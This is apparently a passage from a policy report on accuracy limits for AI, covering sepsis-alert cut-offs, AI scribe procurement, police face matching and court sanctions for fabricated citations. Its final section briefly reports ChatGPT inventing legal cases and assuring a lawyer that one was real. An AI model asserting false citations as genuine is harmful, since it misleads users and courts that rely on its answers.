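*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI during the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Final rules could take much longer. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and its January 2025 draft guidance on managing them over their lifetime is still not final.

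## How hospitals choose alert cut-offs and check AI locally

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device. A hospital that buys it then decides whether to use it, in which wards, at what cut-off, and when to stop. For a lot of hospital software, only the hospital makes decisions about errors, because no regulator has reviewed the software.

### Software that FDA does not review

Device law generally does not cover scheduling and billing software or most AI note-taking tools. Software that advises clinicians is harder to classify. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of it, broadly where a clinician can check the basis for the advice and does not have to rely on it.

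The scope of this exemption is disputed. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, argued in the American Enterprise Institute's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that Congress meant to regulate such tools by their clinical use, not by how sophisticated their analysis is. FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter and, according to RAPS, treated software as a device in urgent situations where clinicians "may not have the opportunity or impetus" to use their own judgement.

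Sepsis alerts seem to fit that description. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Yet Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that reached hundreds of US hospitals without FDA review.

Some developers deliberately avoid FDA oversight, for instance by not making explicit medical claims, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026). The Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, from a think tank that favours lighter regulation, adds that developers leave out urgent alerts and specific probabilities for the same reason. If that is common, the law is discouraging developers from showing doctors the probabilities that the cost rule requires.

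### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The sepsis model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when it passes the hospital's cut-off. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital with the patients' outcomes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

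At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients for each true case. The model was not much better than chance, since flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the cases.

Doctors had already recognized many of the cases the model caught. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

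Epic had reported better results. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. Hospitals assign those codes for payment, and they are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could simply mean that a doctor already suspected an infection. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues found that the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance once they excluded scores from after treatment had begun.

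### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the systems, the researchers found the cut-off at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

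| Health system | Cut-off needed | Flagged patients with sepsis | Patients assessed per true case | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 7.7 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 3.8 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 4.0 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 5.0 | 20% |

The new model did better than the old one everywhere. On the same patients and at the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients the old model flagged had sepsis. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only the scores it gave before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

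A cut-off that works in one hospital can fail in another. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. The model tended to do worse at the two big referral hospitals, where patients have more complicated conditions and more of them develop sepsis after admission.

The 60% looks generous given the last column. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis before then. Counting those patients as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity to about 42%. The alert would not have helped them, though doctors may well have spotted many of them anyway because they were already very ill on arrival.

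### Two cut-offs and the staff to check them

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston, tested the new model before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 visits, 2.9% of which involved sepsis. The table converts the paper's figures for two cut-offs into numbers per 10,000 visits.

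| | Cut-off of 9 | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 60% |
| Patients flagged | 2,120 | about 880 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 242 | 176 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 52 | 118 |
| Patients assessed per true case | 8.7 | 5 |

The averages in the last row don't show the extra work needed to catch more cases. Moving from the higher cut-off to the lower one means assessing 1,240 more patients to catch 66 more cases, or about 19 more patients for each extra case.

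Under the cost rule, the lower cut-off is better if missing a case of sepsis is more than about 18 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment. Most people would probably say it is, since the assessment may take a nurse a few minutes and sepsis can kill. But the rule assumes that somebody responds to every alert.

The nine hospitals together see about 1,180 patients a day. The lower cut-off would flag 250 of them and the higher one 104. If each assessment took ten minutes, the lower cut-off would create 42 hours of work a day and the higher one 17.

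Now suppose the staff have time for only 100 assessments a day. If they respond to the lower cut-off's 250 alerts in no particular order, they will find about 11 cases. With the higher cut-off, they will find about 20, even though the lower one looks safer on paper.

Hospitals therefore often work out how many alerts their nurses can handle and set the cut-off to produce about that many. Staffing then determines the share of cases missed, and nobody has to judge whether that share is acceptable. Wong and colleagues describe their 60% benchmark as a highly sensitive cut-off, whereas FDA's rule for skin cancer devices normally requires 90%. The comparison is a little unfair because clinicians also look for sepsis without the alert, so they may catch cases that the model misses.

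The number of assessments per case also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues found that 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis by the definition used to train the model, but only 5.9% had it by a definition that US health officials use for surveillance. Clinicians would therefore assess about 9 flagged patients for each case under the first definition and about 17 under the second.

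### Counting patients or counting alerts

A patient who stays for a week gets hundreds of scores and can set off many alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much this matters. They ran the new model without local retraining at three hospitals near Boston, using a cut-off of 25, Epic's recommended starting point.

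There were 6 false alarms for every correct one when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Medical papers usually report the first figure, but the second is closer to what a nurse experiences.

Counting by stay also overstates how well the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it. Half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. The hourly method can understate the model's performance, because it counts an alert ten hours before sepsis as false even though the warning may have been useful.

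Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours to spare staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts. But in Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, the same pause made the model's ranking of patients little better than guessing. Early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis, and each one muted the alerts that followed, possibly including one that staff needed to see. Testing a model without muting therefore doesn't show how well it will work once the hospital mutes repeat alerts.

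### Testing before anyone sees an alert

A hospital can begin by running the model on its old records, which is inexpensive and quickly shows whether the model is too inaccurate to be useful. The hospital also has to write a query that identifies past sepsis cases, and mistakes in the query will look like mistakes in the model. Mass General Brigham's researchers checked their query by reading a random sample of 35 patient records. They had retrained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023 and kept those visits out of the later test.

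Old records can mislead, for example when staff entered a result hours after the event. The next step is therefore to run the model silently, which FDA calls shadow deployment. Mass General Brigham did this from March to August 2024. The researchers had decided in advance which kinds of cut-off to report, including one that caught at least 80% of sepsis cases and one at which at least 15% of flagged patients had sepsis. They also broke the results down by ward, type of hospital, sex and race, and their weekly checks found no change in accuracy.

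Their targets described possible ways to run the model and were not acceptance criteria, because the study does not specify a result that would have ruled out a launch. That leaves more room for judgement than the IDx-DR trial did, and a hospital that has spent months preparing a system may be inclined to use it.

Testing a model silently is easiest before a hospital starts using alerts. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied already relied on Epic's old model, so they could not turn off its alerts to test both versions silently. Instead, they switched to the new model and ran the old one in the background.

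### Launch, monitoring and withdrawal

A silent test cannot show how staff will respond, which is a reason to launch in one department first. At Mass General Brigham, the model distinguished patients best in the emergency department and worst in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. That would favour starting in the emergency department. But the best-balanced cut-off flagged 36% of patients admitted from there, so even a limited launch could create a lot of work.

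Once staff can see the alerts, errors become harder to count. The Sepsis-3 definition requires antibiotics and a laboratory culture, along with signs of organ damage. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, those orders can cause a patient to meet the definition, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model's launch, which is reassuring, but the old model's alerts could already have had the same effect.

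Small hospitals see too few sepsis cases to measure an alert's sensitivity precisely in a short time. Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals together recorded about 240 cases a week, enough to notice a large fall in sensitivity fairly soon. The two smallest recorded a combined 102 cases in five and a half months. A hospital of that size would need about half a year to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 13 percentage points.

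Staff reports can help fill the gap. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such reports are better at revealing false alarms than misses, because staff are unlikely to notice when an alert fails to appear.

Finally, somebody needs the authority to switch the system off and a rule for when to do it. A hospital might decide to suspend alerts if, for two months in a row, fewer than one in ten flagged patients has sepsis. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute, a researcher called local validation "nonnegotiable" and said that hospitals must also govern how they retire tools.

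Hospitals seem to be weakest at withdrawing models. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after Epic released a better version. The model's accuracy varied a lot between hospitals, so some may have had local results that justified keeping it, while others may never have checked.

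Even a hospital that follows every step learns mainly how accurate its alerts are, and little about whether they save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model might do so. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the hospital introduced the model, but the hospital may also have started to notice milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

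### How many hospitals check

Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of those hospitals had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

In the next year's survey, 71% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 said they had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63%, and 57% said they had done so for bias, up from 44%. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had evaluated accuracy. These answers probably overstate the amount of good testing, because "evaluated" could mean anything from a six-month silent run to a few hours of work in a spreadsheet.

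Hospitals that can test AI models more easily are more likely to do so. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to larger groups or built their own models. A small independent hospital that uses the models its records company supplies may need local testing most, because its patients may differ most from those the developer used. It also has the fewest cases and staff for testing.

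### A certificate without an error rate

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, so it is well placed to push them to test AI locally. In June 2025, it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit founded by clinicians, to write guidance and create a certificate (Joint Commission, 2025).

The Joint Commission and CHAI released their guidance that September. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, explains that the guidance is voluntary and covers oversight, privacy, data security, error reporting and bias. The guidance calls for appropriate local validation and monitoring, but Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development* quotes a statement that these policies may be "flexibly interpreted" to suit a hospital's circumstances. This flexibility makes the guidance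 usable in a rural clinic, but it also means two hospitals can follow it with very different amounts of testing.

The voluntary certificate followed in June 2026. It covers how a hospital governs, monitors and evaluates AI and trains its staff. It does not validate or certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, announced that it had received the first certificate in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026).

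Certification shows that a hospital has a process for finding errors, but it does not limit how many errors the hospital may accept. It could still affect decisions to withdraw a model, because an inspector can ask who is responsible for switching the model off and what would prompt them to do it. If the Joint Commission made such questions part of ordinary accreditation, hospitals would find them much harder to ignore than a voluntary certificate.

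### Separate rules for academic hospitals

In 2026, Gottlieb argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress should create a specific set of rules for AI models developed and used in academic medical centres, which combine patient care with teaching and research. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes his proposal as a middle course between applying the rules for commercial devices and leaving these models unregulated. Three experts told the publication that they supported the plan.

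There is a good case for not requiring device review for every model a hospital builds for its own patients. Such a model does not need to work across the country, and the people who built it can watch it, retrain it or turn it off. Device review suits a finished product that a company sells to outside customers. Requiring it for every in-house model could stop useful work or encourage hospitals to avoid asking whether the law applies.

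Gottlieb has long favoured lighter regulation in this area. In 2025, he wanted the FDA to exempt more decision-support software from review before sale. Healthcare Dive noted that he was then a partner at a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI, a health technology company. His new proposal would at least impose some rules on models that might otherwise have none.

Its main weakness is its focus on the hospitals that need the least help. Hospitals that build their own models already test more often, but most hospitals get predictive AI from the company that supplies their electronic record system. Rules for academic centres would not help a rural hospital with an untested sepsis alert.

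Congress would also have to define "developed". Epic chose the method and inputs for the model at Mass General Brigham, and the hospital group trained it on its own patients' data. If local training makes a purchased model count as developed by the hospital, a company could put the same product into many academic hospitals under the lighter rules. Otherwise, those rules would exclude one of the most widely used hospital models.

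## Accuracy requirements when public bodies buy and configure AI

A hospital that finds a model inaccurate after buying it can switch it off, but it may still have to pay for it. A buyer has more power before it signs, while suppliers still want the sale. Public bodies can use several contract and tender terms to limit errors:

| Term | Who measures | What happens if the product falls short |
|---|---|---|
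| Minimum accuracy in the tender | The buyer or an outside tester, before the award | The bidder is out, however cheap its product |
| Weight for accuracy in the scoring | The buyer's evaluators | The bidder loses points, which it can make up elsewhere |
| Trial on the buyer's own data | The buyer | The buyer rejects the product or withholds payment |
| Warranty | Usually the buyer, who has to prove a breach | The supplier fixes the product or pays compensation |
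| Right to audit | The buyer or its auditor, using the supplier's records | Nothing automatic, but the buyer gains evidence |
| Right to leave | Nobody, if the buyer needs no reason | The buyer moves to another supplier |

Suppose a contract allows serious errors in at most 5% of outputs, and the buyer checks 100 of them. With a 95% confidence interval, the supplier can show that its true rate is below 5% only if none of the 100 has a serious error, and the buyer can show that the rate is above 5% only if at least 11 do. If 1 to 10 do, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. The 5% limit is therefore much stricter in a tender that puts this burden on the supplier than in a warranty, which usually leaves it with the buyer.

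### How often AI scribes make mistakes

Public health services are now buying many AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note for the clinician to check. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, using actors and scripts rather than real patients. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each important error. At least one of these errors survived in 31.3% of the notes.

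Some of the errors could have harmed a patient. One note halved the doctor's specified dose of paracetamol. Another replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes made up names and dates that a clinic's system might have supplied. The figure falls to 24.8% when those errors are excluded.

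The count depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues told their models to reject an alleged error if they could find any defensible reason to do so. When the team reviewed about a fifth of the notes again under different standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. In one sample, a physician on the team upheld 20 of the 21 errors the models had accepted, but also judged all nine they had rejected to be real. Either the strict count is too low or clinicians tend to agree with any error someone shows them. Fox works at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools and so gains if buyers worry about errors, but the team has published its prompts and findings for others to check.

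A warranty that allowed errors in 30% of notes would therefore mean little unless the contract also defined an error and specified who decides. The contract would also need to specify whether the rate is per note or per sentence. Fox and colleagues cite a study, by researchers with ties to a vendor, in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences. If those errors were independent, 36% of notes with 30 sentences would contain at least one, which would exceed the 30% limit.

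The same study found that the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%, according to Fox and colleagues. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of the notes they examined themselves. Omissions are probably harder for a clinician to catch than invented details, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

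People also make mistakes in notes. In a vendor's own comparison, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The US Veterans Health Administration led a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. The AI notes scored up to 23 points lower on a 50-point quality scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). NEJM Clinician adds that some recordings were made harder by accents, background noise or masks. The human writers may also have taken more care than a doctor does between appointments.

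A product can score well on quality and still make errors, so a buyer who cares about omissions has to count them. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, testers rated the notes from six products good or excellent even though every product left out information.

### How Ontario scored its suppliers

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, has approved 20 suppliers from which doctors can buy an AI scribe. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency chose them. Suppliers first declared that they met certain requirements, then had to score 371 out of 530 points to get on the list.

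| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 (30%) | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 (25%) | 89 |
| System security | 93 (18%) | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 (10%) | 47 |
| Note formats, speakers and languages | 47 (9%) | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 (5%) | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 (4%) | 12 |

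No scoring criterion had its own minimum. A supplier could score zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still pass with 407 points. A supplier with no presence in Ontario could earn at most 371 points, so it needed full marks on every other criterion to pass. Losing one point for accuracy would have excluded it, even if its product was the most accurate on offer.

To judge accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every supplier the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. All 20 approved suppliers made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented information, such as "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

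These are shares of suppliers, not of notes. Each supplier produced two notes, so the nine that invented something could have done so in anywhere from 9 to 18 of the 40 notes. Two recordings are also too few to show much about any one supplier, since one that produced two perfect notes could still have a true error rate of more than 75%. The results are still worrying, because if errors were rare, most suppliers would have made none in two recordings.

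The suppliers also produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight. They had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited, but the auditor warned that they could have run a recording through the scribe several times and submitted the best note. A scribe that gets half its notes right would produce at least one good note in five attempts 97% of the time. The auditor did not report that any supplier had done this, but recommended live demonstrations.

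The auditor also recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the heavier weights, arguing that its mandatory requirements and scoring together gave these matters enough importance, but it agreed to set minimum scores in future. Minimum scores are the more useful change, because without them a supplier could score zero even on a criterion worth 20% of the points and still pass.

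The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Official guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. More than 5,000 physicians had joined the programme, and Tech News Day's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* says there were no reported cases of patient harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because a doctor who overlooks an omission is unlikely to report it.

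Participants in a discussion summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, pointed out that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025 and that the technology is changing quickly. Better products would make fewer errors but would not fix how Ontario chose between them. Doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026) that the bigger problem was Supply Ontario's reliance on what suppliers said about their own products.

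### What England asks for

Ontario's auditor cited England as having stricter rules. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* directs buyers to a national registry of suppliers. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* says the guidance was last updated on 29 July 2026. To join the registry, a supplier must register its product as a class I medical device and show evidence of benefit in the NHS. Class I is the lowest risk class, and British manufacturers generally declare the compliance of such devices themselves.

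The application in NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) includes a document on the model's accuracy and a recorded demonstration of each feature. These recordings have the same weakness as Ontario's offline notes, because the supplier can submit the best of several attempts. NHS staff give feedback on the videos and check that the paperwork is complete, but NHS England does not endorse the products. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers and makes local NHS bodies responsible for all assurance.

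The local buyer must write a safety case, define its own measures of accuracy and monitor the product with data it collects independently of the manufacturer. It must also make sure users approve each output before anyone acts on it. The guidance gives 99.9% as an example target for system uptime but leaves the accuracy target to the buyer.

A small general practice can't check enough notes to measure a low error rate, but practices could share the work. If twenty practices each checked 50 notes against the same standard, they would have 1,000 between them, enough to measure a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

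### American rules that require a test but not a result

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued one memorandum on how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and another on how they buy it (M-25-22). Neither sets a maximum error rate.

M-25-21 sets its strictest rules for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world use and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it, maintain human oversight, and offer affected people a way to appeal. If the vendor won't reveal how the model works, the agency can send the model test questions, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. The first option is safer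 because the agency sees the model's answers directly.

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and were supposed to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply. Compliance depends on following the steps, so a system with a 1% error rate would not comply if the agency had not tested it. Software that wrongly rejects 8% of benefit claims could comply if the agency had tested it, documented the risk and planned how to reduce it.

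An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding, in writing, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them.

M-25-22 mainly covers the later rows of the first table. It tells agencies to secure contract terms that let them monitor a product's performance and move their data to another vendor. If an agency can't move its data, leaving a vendor may be too expensive even when the contract allows it.

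In December 2025, OMB added M-26-04, which carries out an executive order on large language models. It requires vendors to meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the order, a vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The penalty is unusually clear, but the standard has no numerical threshold, so a vendor and an agency could easily disagree about how many false answers a truth-seeking model may give.

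### A blank space in Europe's model contract

Public buyers in the European Union can use a set of model contract clauses for AI, which a group working with the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. Like the AI Act, they require an appropriate level of accuracy, but they also include an annex where the parties write down that level and how to measure it. The full version gives the buyer a right to audit the supplier.

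This comes closer to a numeric limit than the NHS guidance or the American memoranda, if the buyer fills in the annex and names the unit. But the clauses are only an attachment to a contract, and they leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main agreement. A buyer could therefore write a good limit into the annex and have no agreed remedy when the supplier misses it.

### Police forces that choose their own cut-off

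Buyers of face-matching software can change its error rate after the purchase by moving the cut-off on the score for how similar two faces are. The same cut-off can produce different error rates in different products, and a cut-off of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of matches are right.

In live face matching, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. According to Computer Weekly, a match-score cut-off of 0.6 would produce a false match for one person in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images. With 1,000 images, the rate was one in 60,000, because each passer-by was compared with fewer faces. A limit on false alerts therefore needs to specify both the cut-off and the length of the watchlist.

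NPL found no statistically significant differences between ethnic groups or between men and women at a threshold of 0.6. However, false matches were so rare that the test could have missed a real difference between groups. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge welcomed the test but said that fair and accountable use would take more work.

Street use has produced fewer false alerts than the test suggested. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct and that they led to 962 arrests. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies ten false alerts among about 3.3 million faces. A rate of one in 6,000 would have meant about 550. The figures exclude wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise, so they cannot show whether the cut-off was too strict.

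A ceiling on false alerts can sound strict and still be too loose. A limit of one per 1,000 faces would have allowed about 3,300 false alerts in that year, more than the total number of alerts. NPL recommends a cut-off of 0.64, and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, has adopted it. But Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* notes that forces can choose a lower cut-off and that there is no legal standard for accuracy.

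### The stricter cut-off that lasted a month

Police also search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, for matches to an image of a suspect. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey use police documents to describe a dispute over the cut-off for these searches. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from an NPL review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

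The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to the police documents, the change "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The police argue that a match is only a lead. The Home Office says that trained officers review the results before anyone takes further action, and as of November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. If a false lead takes an officer a few minutes to rule out and a missed one leaves a rapist free, the cost rule favours a low cut-off.

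Critics object that wrong matches harm innocent people, though nobody knows how many the police have questioned as a result. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face matching, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also argued that wrong matches waste police time.

The published figures don't show how many of the 420 lost results were correct, so they can't settle the argument. With the stricter cut-off, the police lost very few useful leads if nearly all of those results were wrong, but 210 per 1,000 searches if half were right. The police could find out by rerunning searches from solved cases at both cut-offs and counting how often the results include the person who turned out to be guilty.

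The National Physical Laboratory tested the system again and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. According to Wilding and Boffey, the system wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women at some settings.

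An overall limit could hide these differences. If 80% of searches were for white people, 10% for Asian people and 10% for Black people, the combined false positive rate would be just under 1%. The system would meet a 1% limit even though its rate for Black people was more than five times that. A buyer who wants to protect every group has to set a limit for each group and test enough people in each. Ontario's auditor found the same weakness in a face-matching service for checking people's identity online, which the vendor had tested on 214 people. If 20 of them came from one ethnic group and the software made no errors on them, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 17%.

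The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would test it in early 2026. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which cut-off the old system used, so outsiders could not tell which of NPL's error rates applied to real searches.

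## Court sanctions for fabricated citations

Courts generally do not test or approve the AI tools that lawyers use to draft filings, whereas a public buyer can write an accuracy limit into a contract. A lawyer may write a brief with any chatbot, whatever its error rate, but whoever signs the brief is responsible for every false citation in it.

### What a lawyer has to check

In US federal trial courts, the main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates generative AI. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so a lawyer who researches a point properly and still gets it wrong has not broken the rule.

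For invented cases, the standard of effort works almost like an error limit of zero. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court in New York held that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite and so confirm that they exist. Nobody can read a case that doesn't exist, so citing one is nearly conclusive evidence that the lawyer skipped this step. The percentage of invented cases hardly matters. In her ruling in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, New York federal judge Failla recounts telling a lawyer that a quarter of the cases in his brief were fake. He corrected her to 14 out of 60. She accepted the figure but wrote that this was still "14 fake cases too many".

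Judges tolerate small errors. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Bush (2026) counted more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements in one set of appeals, but left out typos and sloppy references because ordinary carelessness could explain them.

Appeals courts have their own rules against frivolous appeals and unprofessional conduct. Every federal court also has inherent powers because it needs them to run its proceedings. A judge can use these powers to fine or disqualify a lawyer, or even end the case, but usually only for bad faith. A lawyer who deliberately avoids finding out whether citations are real can meet that test.

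Professional rules also require lawyers to be competent and to tell courts the truth. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* requires anyone who uses generative AI for a filing to verify that every case exists, every quotation appears in the case cited, and every paraphrase is a reasonable reading of the case. A quick database search is enough for the first check, but the third requires reading the case.

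Courts disagree about whether AI needs a rule of its own. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the idea after commenters pointed out that lawyers already had to file accurate information. Florida has chosen an explicit rule, which requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

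England's High Court took a similar view of lawyers' duties in Ayinde (June 2025), a judgment covering two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of 45 citations were to nonexistent cases, and the solicitor had relied on research by his own client. The judges held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources. They listed penalties ranging from public criticism to contempt of court, and referred the lawyers to their regulators. While American sanctions have mostly fallen on individual lawyers, the English judges also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such errors, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had done so.

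### From $5,000 to $110,000

The first prominent American case was Mata v. Avianca (2023), in which a passenger's lawyers sued an airline and cited seven cases invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer that it was. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Later penalties have varied enormously:

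| Case | False material | Money | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca (New York, 2023) | 7 invented cases | $5,000 | Letters to the client and the judges |
| Fletcher v. Experian (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | 16 fabricated quotations, 5 other misstatements | $2,500 | None in the order |
| Whiting v. City of Athens (Sixth Circuit, 2026) | More than two dozen fake citations and misstatements | $30,000, plus opponents' fees and double costs | Referral for possible discipline |
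| Heimkes v. Fairhope (Alabama, 2026) | Invented cases and false statements of law in several filings | $55,597 in opponents' fees | Reprimand, which the lawyer must show to other courts for a year |
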